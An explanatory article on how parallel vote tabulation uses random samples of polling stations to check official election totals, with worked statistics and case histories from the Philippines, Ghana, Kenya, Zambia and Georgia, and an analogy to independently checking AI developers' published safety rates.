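# Independent random sampling as a check on published totals: parallel vote tabulation, exit polls and AI developers' safety figures

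## Checking a published total with an independent sample

An official aggregate is a total or rate published by the body whose conduct it describes. For example, a government announces each candidate's share of the national vote in an election it ran, or a company that sells an AI model reports how often the model behaved safely in the company's own tests. The public usually can't recompute the published number from the thousands of smaller results behind it. One way to check it is to obtain a random sample of those results independently and see whether the number fits them. Election monitors have done this since the 1980s through parallel vote tabulation (PVT), in which observers collect the counts from a random sample of polling stations. Exit polls, which ask voters how they voted, attempt a similar check less directly.

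People who are given a published total may be unable to recompute it. On 15 February 1986 the national assembly of the Philippines proclaimed that Ferdinand Marcos, the sitting president, had won re-election by roughly 53 percent to 47, but no Filipino voter could add up the returns from tens of thousands of precincts. A system card is an AI developer's published report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of harmful requests, give or take 0.73 points, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. A response counted as harmless if it did not facilitate the harm the user had asked for. Readers of the card do not have the full set of requests, the model's answers or the verdict on each answer.

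### Three questions about a total

People who distrust a number like these may be distrusting quite different things, and evidence that settles one doubt can leave another untouched.

The simplest doubt about a published total is whether the publisher correctly added up the item-level results, one per polling station in an election and one per prompt or conversation in an AI test. If every station reports its count honestly but the national total does not equal their sum, someone changed or miscounted the figures while combining them.

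A total can be added up correctly and still be false if the records behind it are false. Officials can stuff a ballot box, for example, or write down a count that never took place. In an AI test, the record is a verdict by a grader, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a violation. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Many such answers discouraged drug use but still counted as violations because they included procedural detail. A laxer grader would have produced a higher rate of answers without violations from the same test, with no error in the arithmetic.

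The last question is whether the parts cover what the reader cares about. An election can have honest counts and an honest total even if the government kept the opposition off the air or the opposition's supporters off the voter rolls. *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025), a guide from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body, warns that a PVT that confirms the official result can lend legitimacy to a flawed election if the observers looked only at the tabulation.

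Anthropic's figures raise the same issue. The 94.67 percent rate is for the bare model, as a programmer might access it directly. The rate was 99.53 percent on claude.ai, the company's consumer service, where a system prompt adds standing safety instructions to each conversation. The gap of almost five points is more than six times the stated margin on the lower figure, but neither figure is wrong. Anthropic ran both tests without the real-time monitoring it applies in production. Neither figure directly measures how the model behaves inside another company's app, under that company's instructions.

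A PVT mainly checks the addition. WFD explains that the observers also watch the voting at their sampled stations, so they gather some evidence about the records too. A PVT does not check coverage, which is why WFD advises against using it as a replacement for observing the rest of the electoral process.

### What a random sample can tell

Suppose a country has 10,000 polling stations of equal size and monitors can visit 400 of them. The full list of 10,000 is the sampling frame. In a simple random sample, every station on the frame has the same chance of selection, so neither the government nor the monitors can choose stations that suit them.

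At the 400 stations candidate A averages 52 percent of the vote. Results differ a good deal from place to place: their standard deviation, which measures the typical distance of a station's result from the average, is 15 points. A different draw of 400 stations would have given a slightly different average. The standard error measures how much that average would vary from one draw to the next:

standard error = 15 / √400 = 0.75 points

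Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin of error at the conventional 95 percent level, here about 1.5 points, so the interval runs from 50.5 to 53.5 percent. If monitors repeated the draw many times and built an interval this way around each average, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true share. An official result of 51.5 percent would be consistent with the sample, but one of 48 percent would lie more than five standard errors from the sample average, too far for chance in the draw to be a plausible explanation.

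The size of the country barely affects the margin. A sample of 400 stations would give almost the same margin if there were 100,000 stations instead of 10,000. The 15 points matter a great deal because, as WFD notes, the margin depends partly on the size of the sample but mostly on how alike the stations are. If each station has 500 voters, the sample contains 200,000 votes, but it is a cluster sample, made up of 400 groups whose members resemble one another. Neighbours tend to vote alike, so the five-hundredth ballot from one village adds little information to the first 499. Treating the votes as 200,000 separately chosen people would give a margin of about 0.2 points, which is roughly seven times too small.

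The margin of error covers only chance variation in the draw. Suppose that 80 of the 400 stations never report, and that they are in areas where candidate A is weak and averages 40 percent. If A averages 55 percent at the other 320 stations, the estimate is 55 percent, three points higher than the 52 percent that all 400 would have given. The margin calculated from the 320 reports is still about 1.5 points. Statisticians call this kind of error bias. It pushes the estimate in one direction, so it does not average out over repeated draws. A bigger sample does not help either. If the monitors draw 1,600 stations and a similar fifth of them fail to report, the margin shrinks to about 0.75 points, but the estimate is still three points too high.

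### The Philippines in 1986 and Chile in 1988

In the first famous independent count, the National Citizens' Movement for Free Elections (NAMFREL), a volunteer organisation in the Philippines, set out to collect a copy of the tally from every precinct rather than from a random sample. It was checking the presidential election of 7 February 1986, in which Corazon Aquino challenged Marcos. According to *Power to the Process*, a 1990 Christian Science Monitor article on independent counts, NAMFREL hoped either to deter the regime from tampering or to provide a basis for identifying the real winner.

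Forty-eight hours after the polls closed, the government's election commission had tabulated 28.2 percent of precincts and showed Marcos ahead by 150,000 votes, while NAMFREL had tabulated 46.2 percent and showed Aquino ahead by 750,000. That evening more than fifteen computer technicians walked out of the commission's tabulation centre. Their spokesperson said that the figures on their printouts did not match those on the public board. The head of the centre denied any manipulation and blamed the inconsistencies on a new system he had brought in to speed up the count.

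NAMFREL had almost finished its count on 17 February, with 69.03 percent of precincts tallied. It had counted 7,502,601 votes for Aquino and 6,787,556 for Marcos, or 52.5 percent to 47.5 percent. The assembly had already proclaimed Marcos the winner.

The precincts missing from NAMFREL's count were not a random selection, so its 70 percent coverage is weaker evidence than it seems next to the 4 percent in the example above. Officials shut NAMFREL's poll-watchers out of four provinces entirely, ruling-party supporters drove volunteers away elsewhere, some local officials refused to hand over signed forms, and in some areas NAMFREL had no organisation. The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American body that helped to lead an international observer mission to the election, also recounts that electoral officials obstructed the collection of polling-station results.

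If the missing precincts were of average size, they held about 6.4 million votes. If Marcos had won about 65 percent of those, his national share would have been roughly 53 percent, and the official result and NAMFREL's would both have been correct. Ruling-party strongmen controlled some of the missing areas, so a vote that lopsided was conceivable. NAMFREL's national total alone therefore could not prove that the assembly's total was false.

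Comparisons lower down were much harder to explain away. In Ilocos Norte, Marcos's home province, the assembly's tally gave Aquino 718 votes with 99 percent of precincts included. NAMFREL's forms from just 29 percent of the precincts already held 1,937 votes for her. A part cannot exceed the whole, and no assumption about the missing precincts can repair that. Thirteen provinces showed discrepancies of this kind, which cost Aquino 171,183 votes and Marcos 75,739. In the municipality of Sogod the commission had authorised 55 precincts, but the provincial canvassers received returns from 58. The 55 authorised precincts had split 6,371 to 5,876 for Marcos; the three extra ones went 900 to 9. (The ruling party's representative said that officials had split some precincts before election day.)

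These are errors of addition, in which the total includes figures that don't belong in it. The same election also had false records and poor coverage, and a copy of the precinct tally was of little use against either. Eight precincts in the province of Ilocos Sur reported a turnout of 100 percent and 100 percent of the vote for Marcos, which would mean that the opposition's own representative on each precinct board had voted for him. NAMFREL could have copied those forms accurately and still reported a false result. The opposition's coordinator said that in Eastern Samar the ruling party took a census before the election, then had known opposition sympathisers struck from the voter lists or moved to distant polling places. A tally sheet would not show the people who were kept from voting.

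NAMFREL's count became the basis for judging who had really won. Filipinos protested in the streets against the official result, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Aquino became president before the month ended.

The first independent count of this kind to use a statistical sample took place in Chile, in the plebiscite of October 1988. Voters rejected eight more years of rule by General Augusto Pinochet by about 56 percent to 44. The Committee for Free Elections, a Chilean civic group, based its quick count on a sample of polling places instead of trying to reach them all, so it needed fewer volunteers. NAMFREL had gathered whatever results it could get and had no way to calculate a margin of error. A group that chooses its stations at random beforehand can calculate one, and it also knows exactly which stations have failed to report.

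### The comparison with AI developers' figures

Applying this check to AI developers' safety figures relies on an analogy with elections that needs testing. The closest published comparisons draw on other parts of election practice.

*GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) adapts the risk-limiting audit, in which officials examine randomly drawn ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong or they have counted every ballot by hand. It aims to find the best of several AI agents on a fixed set of tasks without running every agent on every task in full. Partial runs give a provisional leader, which plays the role of the reported winner. The method then draws full runs at random until the risk of certifying the wrong agent falls below a set limit, 5 percent in the experiments. One component resembles a PVT in that it spot-checks 150 results, drawn at random from those the method would otherwise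 accept without a full run. This check detected a problem in 94 percent of the trials in which 2 percent of the accepted results were wrong. But Panda's auditor can fill in any missing result by paying for the computing time, and nobody in that setting has a motive to withhold one.

In a funding proposal, Genevieve Shea, a former election observer for the US government, describes a *frontier ai election evaluation framework* that would give domestic election monitors sets of prompts and testing protocols to find out how AI systems perform when voters ask them about an election. This would produce new evidence about the systems but would not check the developers' published totals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous third-party verification of developers' own claims. It argues that corporate financial statements, consumer products and food supply chains all get stricter outside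 scrutiny than AI in several respects.

Polling-station staff count the ballots in front of observers, who write down the result before any central office has produced a total. An AI developer, by contrast, typically writes the prompts, runs the model, grades the answers and computes the rate internally, with no stage at which outsiders can record a result. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, so publishing more would not be enough and auditors would need deep, secure access. Outsiders can send their own prompts to the released model, but this produces new results, which is closer to holding a second election in a few hundred precincts than to checking the returns from the first.

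## How a parallel vote tabulation is carried out

An observer who writes down a polling station's result before anyone adds it to a total holds one of the several hundred records that make up a PVT. Brothers, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Process and Results Verification for Transparency*, explain how citizen groups get from such records to an estimate for a whole country. They wrote the guide for NDI, drawing on nearly 170 PVTs in more than 50 countries. (NDI now calls the method PRVT, after the guide's title, because observers assess the voting and counting as well as the results.)

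### Drawing the stations

The group starts with the list of polling stations, which it usually gets from the election commission. The list has to show every place where officials count ballots, since one polling centre may hold several stations with separate counts. It also has to include overseas stations if enough citizens vote from abroad to affect the outcome. Commissions often finish the list only shortly before election day, and the group can't assign observers until it has drawn its sample. Brothers and colleagues consider a PVT impossible without an accurate list in good time.

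A sample drawn from the official list of stations can't include a station that isn't on it. If extra precincts like the three in Sogod had turned up all over the Philippines in 1986, the sample would have missed them, and their votes would have appeared only as a gap between the sample and the official total.

Most groups sample between 500 and 1,500 stations. Observers in Montenegro covered about 270 of roughly 1,250 stations in 2020, and observers in Indonesia covered 1,500 of about 500,000 in 2004. Brothers and colleagues warn against choosing a fixed percentage of the stations, because the precision of the estimate hardly depends on that percentage. They also see good reasons to keep the sample small, since every extra station needs another observer to recruit, train and supervise, and a badly trained observer may send wrong figures or go to the wrong station. But the sample also has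 to be large enough to pass a "laugh test" with a public that may not believe a few hundred stations can represent a country.

Before the draw, groups usually sort the list into strata, such as regions or urban and rural areas, and give each stratum a proportional share of the sample. For Ghana's 2012 presidential election, the Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO, 2012) drew 1,500 of 26,003 stations. The Upper East Region had 4.4 percent of the stations, so it received 4.4 percent of the sample, or 66 places. Within the region, the constituency of Navrongo Central had 116 stations and received seven places, and Bolgatanga East had 20 and received one.

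Stratifying prevents an unlucky draw from taking too many stations in one part of the country. It helps most when the strata differ politically. In *Estimating Vote Counts with Limited Electoral Integrity*, Figueiredo, Gomez Duarte and colleagues (2024) used results from 2013 to 2021 to sort polling stations for Venezuela's July 2024 election on a seven-point scale, from most favourable to the opposition to most favourable to the government. Sampling each of the seven groups in proportion to its size prevents the sample from consisting mostly of government strongholds by chance.

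The draw can be simple. NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count*, a chapter of a 2002 handbook, describes how it worked in Peru in 2001. The observers wanted 1,020 of the country's 90,780 stations, or one in 89. They put the list in random order and picked one of 89 numbered slips from a hat. The number was 54, so they took the 54th station on the list, the 143rd, the 232nd and so on.

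Some of the chosen stations will be tiny, remote or hard to reach. Brothers and colleagues rule out replacing them or redrawing the sample until a more convenient one comes up. People in hard-to-reach places often vote differently from people near a main road, so swapping one station for another on these grounds would bias the sample. The guide also tells groups to keep the details of their deployment strictly confidential. Officials who knew which stations were in the sample could obstruct the observers there, or make sure that the results from those stations matched the total they planned to announce.

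### Election day

Each observer stays at one polling station from when staff set it up until they announce the result. Brothers and colleagues say that a PVT is not feasible in countries that require observers to move between stations or bar them from the count. It may also be impossible where officials take the ballots elsewhere for counting, unless observers can travel with the boxes and watch them the whole way.

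The observers write down the figures that the officials announce. They don't count ballots themselves, because only election officials may legally do that. They also record on a form how the day went, including whether the officials counted properly and whether the parties' representatives were present and accepted the result.

In Kenya in 2013, for example, observers from the Elections Observation Group (ELOG) recorded who signed the results at polling stations. According to ELOG's *The Official Results are Consistent with Elections Observation Group's Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2013), the coalition behind Raila Odinga, who lost, had an agent at 87.9 percent of the stations, and the agent signed at 94.9 percent of those. The losing side therefore signed at about 83 percent of all the stations, which is some evidence that the figures announced there matched the ballots.

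Observers now usually report by text message in a fixed format. CODEO's clerks phoned its observers back after receiving their texts to confirm the numbers. NDI's *Collecting and Analyzing Quick Count/PVT Data*, another chapter of the 2002 handbook, describes an older system in which observers phoned the same figures to the data centre, to a regional coordinator and to a private telephone in the capital. If the call to the data centre failed, staff could get the report from the coordinator or the private telephone.

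The analysts look for figures that can't be right, such as 757 votes at a station with a legal maximum of 600. Someone then has to check whether the figure is a typing error or a possible sign of fraud. The analysts also have to avoid publishing too early, because reports from the capital tend to arrive first. In an NDI example, Party A leads in the early reports, but Party B moves ahead once the rural stations report. In 2002, NDI advised waiting until new reports no longer changed the result within any of the strata.

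### From 163,185 voters to 1,020 stations

Peru's figure of 1,020 stations came from a calculation that shows how easily a group can overstate its precision. NDI's handbook first works out how many voters the sample needs:

n = P(1 − P) / [e²/z² + P(1 − P)/N]

Here N is the number of eligible voters, 14,570,774. P is the share of the vote that the analysts expect a candidate to get. They set it at 0.5, which gives the largest and therefore safest sample. The desired margin of error, e, is 0.0032, or 0.32 percentage points, and z depends on the confidence level, here 99 percent. The handbook's answer is 163,185 voters. (It gives z as 2.58 for 99 percent, which would lead to about 160,700; the printed answer corresponds to a z of about 2.6.) Peru had about 160 voters per polling station, so the sample required about 1,020 stations.

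Dividing by 160 changes the result a great deal, whereas rounding z has little effect. The formula applies when analysts pick voters one at a time from the whole electoral roll, but Peru's observers used a cluster sample of 1,020 groups of neighbours.

In the extreme case, everyone in a group gives the same answer. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University, each husband and wife are exactly the same age, so a survey of both partners' ages contains no more information than a survey of one partner from each couple. If all 160 voters at each Peruvian station had voted the same way, the sample would have been only as informative as a sample of 1,020 voters, and its margin of error would have been about 4 points instead of 0.32.

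NDI acknowledges that the true margin of error lies between the figure for voters and the larger figure for stations. That range is wide for a race the analysts expected to be close. Where the margin of error falls depends on how much the stations differ from one another, which nobody knows until the results come in.

### The margin of error for a cluster sample

Brothers and colleagues therefore calculate the margin on election night, from the differences between stations. With their symbols, the standard formula for a cluster sample is:

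margin of error = z × √[ Σ(aᵢ − p·mᵢ)² / (k(k − 1)·m̄²) ]

- aᵢ is the number of votes for the candidate at station i
- mᵢ is the number of valid votes at that station
- m̄ is the average number of valid votes per station
- p is the candidate's share of all the votes in the sample
- k is the number of stations in the sample
- z is 1.96 for a confidence level of 95 percent

The product p·mᵢ is the number of votes the candidate would have received at station i if that station had voted like the sample as a whole. The term in brackets is therefore the station's difference from the average, in votes. The formula squares these differences, so that positives and negatives don't cancel, and adds them up. When all stations are the same size, it reduces to the simpler calculation for 400 stations above. A small correction can be applied to samples that cover a large part of the country, but Brothers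 and colleagues say groups can normally ignore it.

A worked example from McGill University applies the same formula to 30 families with 104 members. Slightly more than one in four members had consulted a doctor, including everyone in several of the families. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is 0.00520, compared with 0.00197 from a formula that treats the 104 people as independent. The ratio between the two, called the design effect, is 2.63, so the sample gives an estimate about as precise as one from 39.5 people chosen one at a time.

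The design effect in an election can be far larger, because a polling station has hundreds of voters. In Ghana, 635,014 people had voted at the 1,492 stations from which CODEO received reports. CODEO estimated that John Dramani Mahama had won 51.38 percent, with a margin of error of 1.33 points. Treating the ballots as independent would have given a margin of about 0.12 points, eleven times too small. The 635,014 ballots gave about the same precision as 5,400 voters drawn individually. In 2002 NDI wrote that groups typically designed their samples for a margin of half a point, which is less than half of CODEO's.

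The same stations can give different margins for different questions. CODEO's margin for turnout in 2012 was only 0.58 points, because turnout varied less from station to station than support for Mahama did. The group used the method again in 2024, and BusinessGhana's *2024 General Elections in Ghana and Related Issues* reports a turnout margin of 0.6 points for the 267 constituencies that the estimate covered.

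In Kenya's 2013 election, the margin of error for the leading candidate, Uhuru Kenyatta, was twice as large as Mahama's in Ghana. Brothers and colleagues put Kenyatta at 50.28 percent, plus or minus 2.68, while ELOG's own statement at the time gave 49.7 percent, plus or minus 2.7. ELOG had a smaller sample of about 1,000 stations, but that explains only part of the difference from Ghana's margin. With 1,000 stations, Ghana's margin would have been about 1.6 points.

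| | Ghana 2012 | Kenya 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the leading candidate | 51.38% | 50.28% |
| Margin of error | 1.33 points | 2.68 points |
| Stations | 1,492 | about 1,000 |
| Typical spread between stations, implied by the margin | about 26 points | about 43 points |
| Equivalent number of individually drawn voters | about 5,400 | about 1,300 |

The rest comes from how polarised the Kenyan stations were. Brothers and colleagues plotted the results station by station. In Ghana, a leading candidate might have 20 percent at one station, 40 or 60 at others and 95 at another. In Kenya, each of the two main candidates tended to have either about 95 percent or about 5.

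A rough calculation shows that this is enough to explain the margin of error. Suppose a candidate has 95 percent at half of 1,000 equally large stations and 5 percent at the other half. Every station is then 45 points from the average of 50. Dividing 45 by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of 1.42 points and a margin of 2.8, close to the real figure. Observers can narrow the margin by adding stations, or by stratifying on past results so that each side's strongholds have the right share of the sample.

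### Two conditions for an estimate

According to Brothers and colleagues, analysts who have checked their reports should make sure that the data meet two conditions before calculating an estimate.

The group needs reports from essentially all of its sampled stations, because the missing ones are rarely a random selection. NDI expected much less in 2002, when it wrote that no national quick count had ever recovered its full sample and that first-time groups typically had about 75 percent of the data within three hours. It recommended drawing extra stations, at least half of them in rural areas, and adjusting the result for the reports still missing.

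Brothers and colleagues reject such adjustments for election results because analysts would have to make assumptions about the missing stations, often using official data, and distrust of that data is a common reason for holding a PVT. Brothers and colleagues list 21 countries in which groups achieved response rates above 98 percent between 2015 and 2021. CODEO's rate in 2012 was 99.5 percent. However, *Dealing with missing data under stratified sampling designs* (2022) reports that no Mexican quick count had received its complete sample in time, and argues that a larger sample would not solve the problem.

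The other condition is that the voting and counting were acceptable. Analysts look for anything unusual in the observers' answers about the day. Suppose that 10 percent of 1,000 sampled stations opened late. Since the stations are a random sample, about 10 percent of all stations in the country did too, give or take 1.9 points. The analysts then check whether the late stations are concentrated in one region and whether the same stations lacked ballots or other materials. They also ask whether the problems hurt one party more than another and whether they were large enough to affect the outcome.

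Deciding whether an election was good enough for a group to publish its PVT results involves judgement. NDI's *Assessing an Election's Quality with a PVT/Quick Count* points out that no election is free of errors and that most are honest mistakes. Mistakes that fall at random across the country usually favour nobody, so systematic ones are the main worry. A group that makes the decision after seeing the results could easily be accused of bias. Brothers and colleagues advise the group's leaders to agree before election day on what they would say in each likely situation, and to draft the statements in advance.

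### Errors that pass into the estimate

A PVT needs an acceptable process because its observers copy the officials' count. If that count includes false votes, so does the estimate.

Suppose every station has 500 genuine ballots and candidate A has 48 percent of them. At one station in five, officials add 100 false ballots for A. The average station now has 520 ballots, 260 of them for A, so the official result is 50 percent. About one in five of the sampled stations also has false ballots, so the PVT gives A about 50 percent too. Both figures are wrong, and a larger sample would only bring the PVT closer to the official result.

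An observer who sits near the ballot box all day has a fair chance of noticing 100 extra ballots. If officials cheat only where there is no observer, the false ballots stay out of the estimate but still enter the official total. The PVT can then reveal the fraud through the gap between the two, even though no observer saw it.

Coercion is harder to catch. A voter threatened by a local boss still marks a genuine ballot, and the officials count it correctly. Observers inside the station can report that people couldn't vote in secret, but they can't see a roadblock a mile away or a threat made the week before. Brothers and colleagues suggest adding mobile observers where this is a concern.

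A false voter roll causes similar difficulties. Observers can record how many people the staff turn away, and they may notice someone voting twice. But they can't detect citizens who stayed home because they knew they weren't on the roll, so a group has to look for them before election day, for instance by auditing a sample of the roll.

Brothers and colleagues describe three scenarios. In the best one, officials run the polling stations properly and add up the results honestly. The group publishes a range for each candidate, the official results fall inside those ranges, and the public has better reason to trust the official results.

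Sometimes the polling stations do their work properly but someone alters the figures on the way to the total. An official result well outside the PVT's range is then evidence of manipulation, and the PVT's estimate can suggest what the true result was. This is roughly what happened in Georgia in 2003. The authorities published results that put the ruling party first, but a PVT by the International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy, a monitoring group, showed that the opposition had won.

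The remaining scenario is widespread manipulation of the voting or counting at polling stations. In this case, Brothers and colleagues tell the group not to calculate any ranges, whatever happened later in the tabulation, because an estimate made from corrupt counts might match the official result and appear to validate a fraudulent election. For the same reason, they are wary of projects that only collect photographs of the results sheets posted outside polling stations, without observing the voting.

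A group that follows this caution and publishes no estimate gives up its check on the addition. The Zimbabwe Electoral Support Network did so in 2013. Before election day it had seen biased media, growing intimidation and large disparities in voter registration between opposition and ruling-party strongholds. It decided to send observers to a random sample of stations anyway, but to report only on how the voting went. The observers found that large numbers of urban voters had been unable to vote. A PVT that matched the official total would not have been evidence against that finding, because the missing votes would have been absent from both figures.

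## Testing the official result against the sample

Once a group has reports from nearly all its sampled stations and no reason to distrust the counts, it can compare its estimate with the official result. It does this with a discrepancy test, which shows whether the two figures differ by more than sampling error would explain.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that analysts keep unless the data count strongly against it. Here the assumption is that the official share equals the share anyone would get by adding up the announced counts from every station in the country. It doesn't cover whether those counts were honest. The test statistic is the gap between the two figures, measured in standard errors:

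z = (official share − sample estimate) / standard error

Dividing a published 95 percent margin of error by 1.96 gives the standard error. If the null hypothesis is true, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95 of every 100 samples. Checking whether the official result lies inside the group's published range is equivalent to checking whether z falls between those two values.

Zambia's presidential election of August 2021 produced a close match. The Christian Churches Monitoring Group (CCMG), a coalition of faith-based organisations, placed observers at 1,500 of the country's 12,152 polling stations. CCMG (2021) gave a range of 57.7 to 60.5 percent for the challenger, Hakainde Hichilema, which means an estimate of 59.1 and a standard error of about 0.71. The official figure was 59.4 percent, so z was about 0.4. Even with a perfectly correct official total, about two samples in three would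 miss it by at least that much. (The official figure left out one of the 156 constituencies, but that one had only 2.3 percent of registered voters.)

CCMG had its results by noon on 13 August but held them back until the electoral commission announced its own. The president, Edgar Lungu, conceded. Brothers and colleagues present this as a case in which a PVT increased confidence in a result, and it may well have helped. But Lungu would have had trouble claiming fraud even without a PVT, because he had lost by 21 points and his own party's agents had signed the results at 97 percent of the sampled stations.

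### How large an error the test can detect

The power of a test is the chance that it rejects the null hypothesis when the null hypothesis is false. It depends on how false the hypothesis is. If the official share is too high by exactly the margin of error, about half of all possible samples will produce a z above 1.96 and half will not, so the test is no better than a coin toss. To raise the chance to 80 percent, the error has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, because 80 percent of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre:

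detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

With the margins that observers calculated from the spread between stations, this comes to about 1.9 points for Ghana in 2012 and 3.8 points for Kenya in 2013. Smaller errors often escape:

| True error in the official share | Chance of detection, Ghana 2012 | Chance of detection, Kenya 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 31% | 11% |
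| 2 points | 84% | 31% |
| 3 points | 99% | 59% |
| 4 points | over 99% | 83% |

When officials take votes from one candidate and give them to the other, each percentage point they move changes the lead by two points. In a two-way race, moving three points would turn a 51.5 to 48.5 percent defeat into a victory by the same score. With Kenya's margin, the test would miss a shift of that size about four times in ten.

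Adding stations improves precision slowly. Kenya's observers would have needed about 4,000 stations instead of 1,000 to match the precision of Ghana's. By 2017 their sample had grown to about 1,700, which would reduce the detectable gap to about 2.9 points if the stations were still as polarised as in 2013.

### What a match establishes

A match means that the test found no error, so its value depends on which errors the test could have found. The match was even closer in Zambia's 2016 presidential election than in 2021. CCMG (2016) estimated Lungu's share at 50.2 percent, plus or minus 2.5, and the official result was 50.4. But Lungu needed more than half of the vote to avoid a run-off, and the range ran from 47.7 to 52.7. If his true share had been 49.5 percent, the test would have had only about one chance in nine of showing that the official figure was wrong. The match was therefore almost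 no evidence on whether Zambia should have held a second round. Brothers and colleagues warn groups that they can't say whether a candidate has cleared a threshold that lies inside the range.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Analysts first choose a tolerance, the largest error they are willing to overlook. The null hypothesis is now that the official result is wrong by at least that much, and the data have to rule this out. Doing so takes two one-sided tests, one for an official share that is too high and one for a share that is too low. If each uses a 5 percent level, both succeed when a 90 percent interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance:

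gap ± 1.645 × standard error

A natural tolerance is the smallest error that would change the outcome. In 2021 Hichilema's official share was 9.4 points above the 50 percent he needed. The 90 percent interval for the gap between the official share and CCMG's estimate ran from about −0.9 to 1.5 points, so CCMG's data easily ruled out an error large enough to change the outcome. In 2016 the tolerance would have been only 0.4 points, and the interval ran from −1.9 to 2.3. Even if its estimate had matched the official share exactly, CCMG would have needed roughly 27 times as many polling stations to rule out an error of that size, which in Zambia amounts to a full count.

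A group has to choose its tolerance before it sees the results, because afterwards it can nearly always find one that its data satisfy.

Two statements in the guide by Brothers and colleagues need correcting. The first is that any value in the range is "just as likely to occur as any other". The statement is meant to stop journalists from treating the point estimate as exact, which is sensible, but estimates from repeated samples cluster around the true total. About 67 percent fall within half a margin of error of it, and only about 28 percent fall between half a margin and a full one. If all distances within the margin were equally common, these two figures would be the same. A group's estimate is nearly seven times as probable if the true total is in the middle of its range as it is if the true total is at one end, so an official result at the edge of the range is a poorer match than one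 in the middle.

The other statement, in a caption about Zambia's 2021 election, is that the official results fell within the margin of error, "meaning the official results were not manipulated". With a margin of error of 1.4 points, the test had an 80 percent chance of catching an error of 2 points, or roughly 95,000 votes. It could easily have missed a smaller fraud. Officials could also have helped one candidate in the north and the other in the south, and the changes would have cancelled out in the national total. CCMG could properly conclude only that its sample fitted the official result and that an error of several points was very unlikely.

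CCMG's statement for 2021 also says that an official result outside the range "has been manipulated". That doesn't follow either, as an election in Georgia had shown a year earlier.

### Georgia in 2020: an error in the check

The International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy (ISFED), whose parallel vote tabulation had contradicted the official result in 2003, sampled Georgia's parliamentary election of 31 October 2020. It estimated that the ruling party, Georgian Dream, had won 45.8 percent of the vote, plus or minus 0.7. With 3,409 of 3,847 precincts counted, the official figure was 48.14 percent, according to Civil.ge's *ISFED Parallel Vote Tabulation Results* (2020).

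The gap of 2.34 points was about 6.6 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. The missing precincts were also unlikely to explain it. If they were of average size, Georgian Dream, which finished on 48.22 percent overall, would have had to win only about 34 percent of their votes for its total to fall even to the top of ISFED's range.

All eight opposition parties that won seats called the election rigged, partly because of irregularities that ISFED and other monitors had raised, according to OC Media's *Georgian election watchdog in hot water over parallel vote count error*. Agenda.ge's *ISFED chair resigns following error in parallel vote count data* (2020) reports that for several weeks opposition parties used ISFED's count as evidence of fabrication.

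On 11 December ISFED published a correction. An internal audit had confirmed its observers' data, but ISFED had found an error in its formula, which included invalid ballots in the total used to calculate each party's share. Its two sets of figures imply about four invalid ballots for every 100 valid ones. Dividing a party's votes by 104 instead of 100 lowers a 47.6 percent share to 45.8 percent. Civil.ge's *ISFED Revises Parallel Vote Tabulation Results* lists the revised estimate, 47.6 percent plus or minus 0.7, alongside the final official result. The gap had shrunk to 0.62 points, or 1.7 standard errors, and the official shares of all ten listed parties were now within ISFED's margins of error.

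The margin of error did not cover a mistake in the formula, but the first set of figures contained a clue. Fraud in favour of one party raises its share and lowers the other parties' shares. In Georgia, eight of the ten parties had a higher share in the official count than in ISFED's estimate. The ten shares added up to 94.5 percent in the official count and 91.1 percent in ISFED's estimate. Either the smallest parties had together lost more than three points in the official count, or the two sets of shares were calculated from different totals.

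Brothers and colleagues now tell groups to find out before election day exactly how the commission calculates each percentage, because some countries do include invalid votes in the denominator. ISFED's head, Elene Nizharadze, resigned over the error. She told Georgia Today that ISFED had planned to inform the public after finishing the audit. Waiting is reasonable in a routine audit, but it left a false figure in circulation for almost six weeks during a dispute over who had won fairly.

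After the corrected match, ISFED still stood by its finding that records didn't add up at 8 percent of stations. The European Platform for Democratic Elections reports in *Review of 2020 parliamentary election PVT confirms numerous discrepancies at polling stations* that these stations had more ballots than recorded voters, and that another 25.8 percent of stations had fewer. The matching totals weren't evidence against these discrepancies, because both totals came from the same station records.

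### Testing many parties at once

ISFED compared ten parties with the official results, and each comparison carries its own risk of a false alarm. If that risk is 5 percent and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among ten is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent

Party shares aren't fully independent, because they have to add up to 100 percent, but testing several of them still raises the chance that at least one will fall outside its range by luck. An observer group that treats any such result as proof of manipulation will accuse some honest election commissions.

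The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten parties, each test uses 0.5 percent, and z has to exceed 2.81 instead of 1.96. Georgian Dream's first gap was far beyond that, so a false alarm couldn't account for it. The stricter threshold reduces power, raising the detectable gap from 2.80 to 3.65 standard errors. A group can avoid much of this loss by naming, before the election, the one or two comparisons that will decide its verdict.

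It is also unremarkable for every official share to fall within the sample's margin of error. For the local elections a year later, Civil.ge's *ISFED Parallel Vote Tabulation Results* (2021) lists 22 comparisons, ten nationwide and twelve in the capital, and every official share is within its margin. If the totals were honest and the comparisons independent, about one share would fall outside its margin on average, and about a third of the time none would.

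### Matching stations one by one

The test of the total has low power mainly because results vary so much between stations. Observers can remove that variation by comparing the count they recorded at each station on election night with the result the commission published for that station. If nobody has changed the figures, the difference is zero, whether the station is a government stronghold or an opposition one.

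The gain is enormous when fraud is concentrated in a few places. Imagine that officials alter 1 percent of a country's stations and raise their candidate's share by 40 points at each. If the stations are of equal size, the national share rises by only 0.4 points. With Ghana's margin of error, the test of the total would detect this about 9 percent of the time, hardly more often than it raises a false alarm. But the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen stations include none of the altered ones is:

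0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00004

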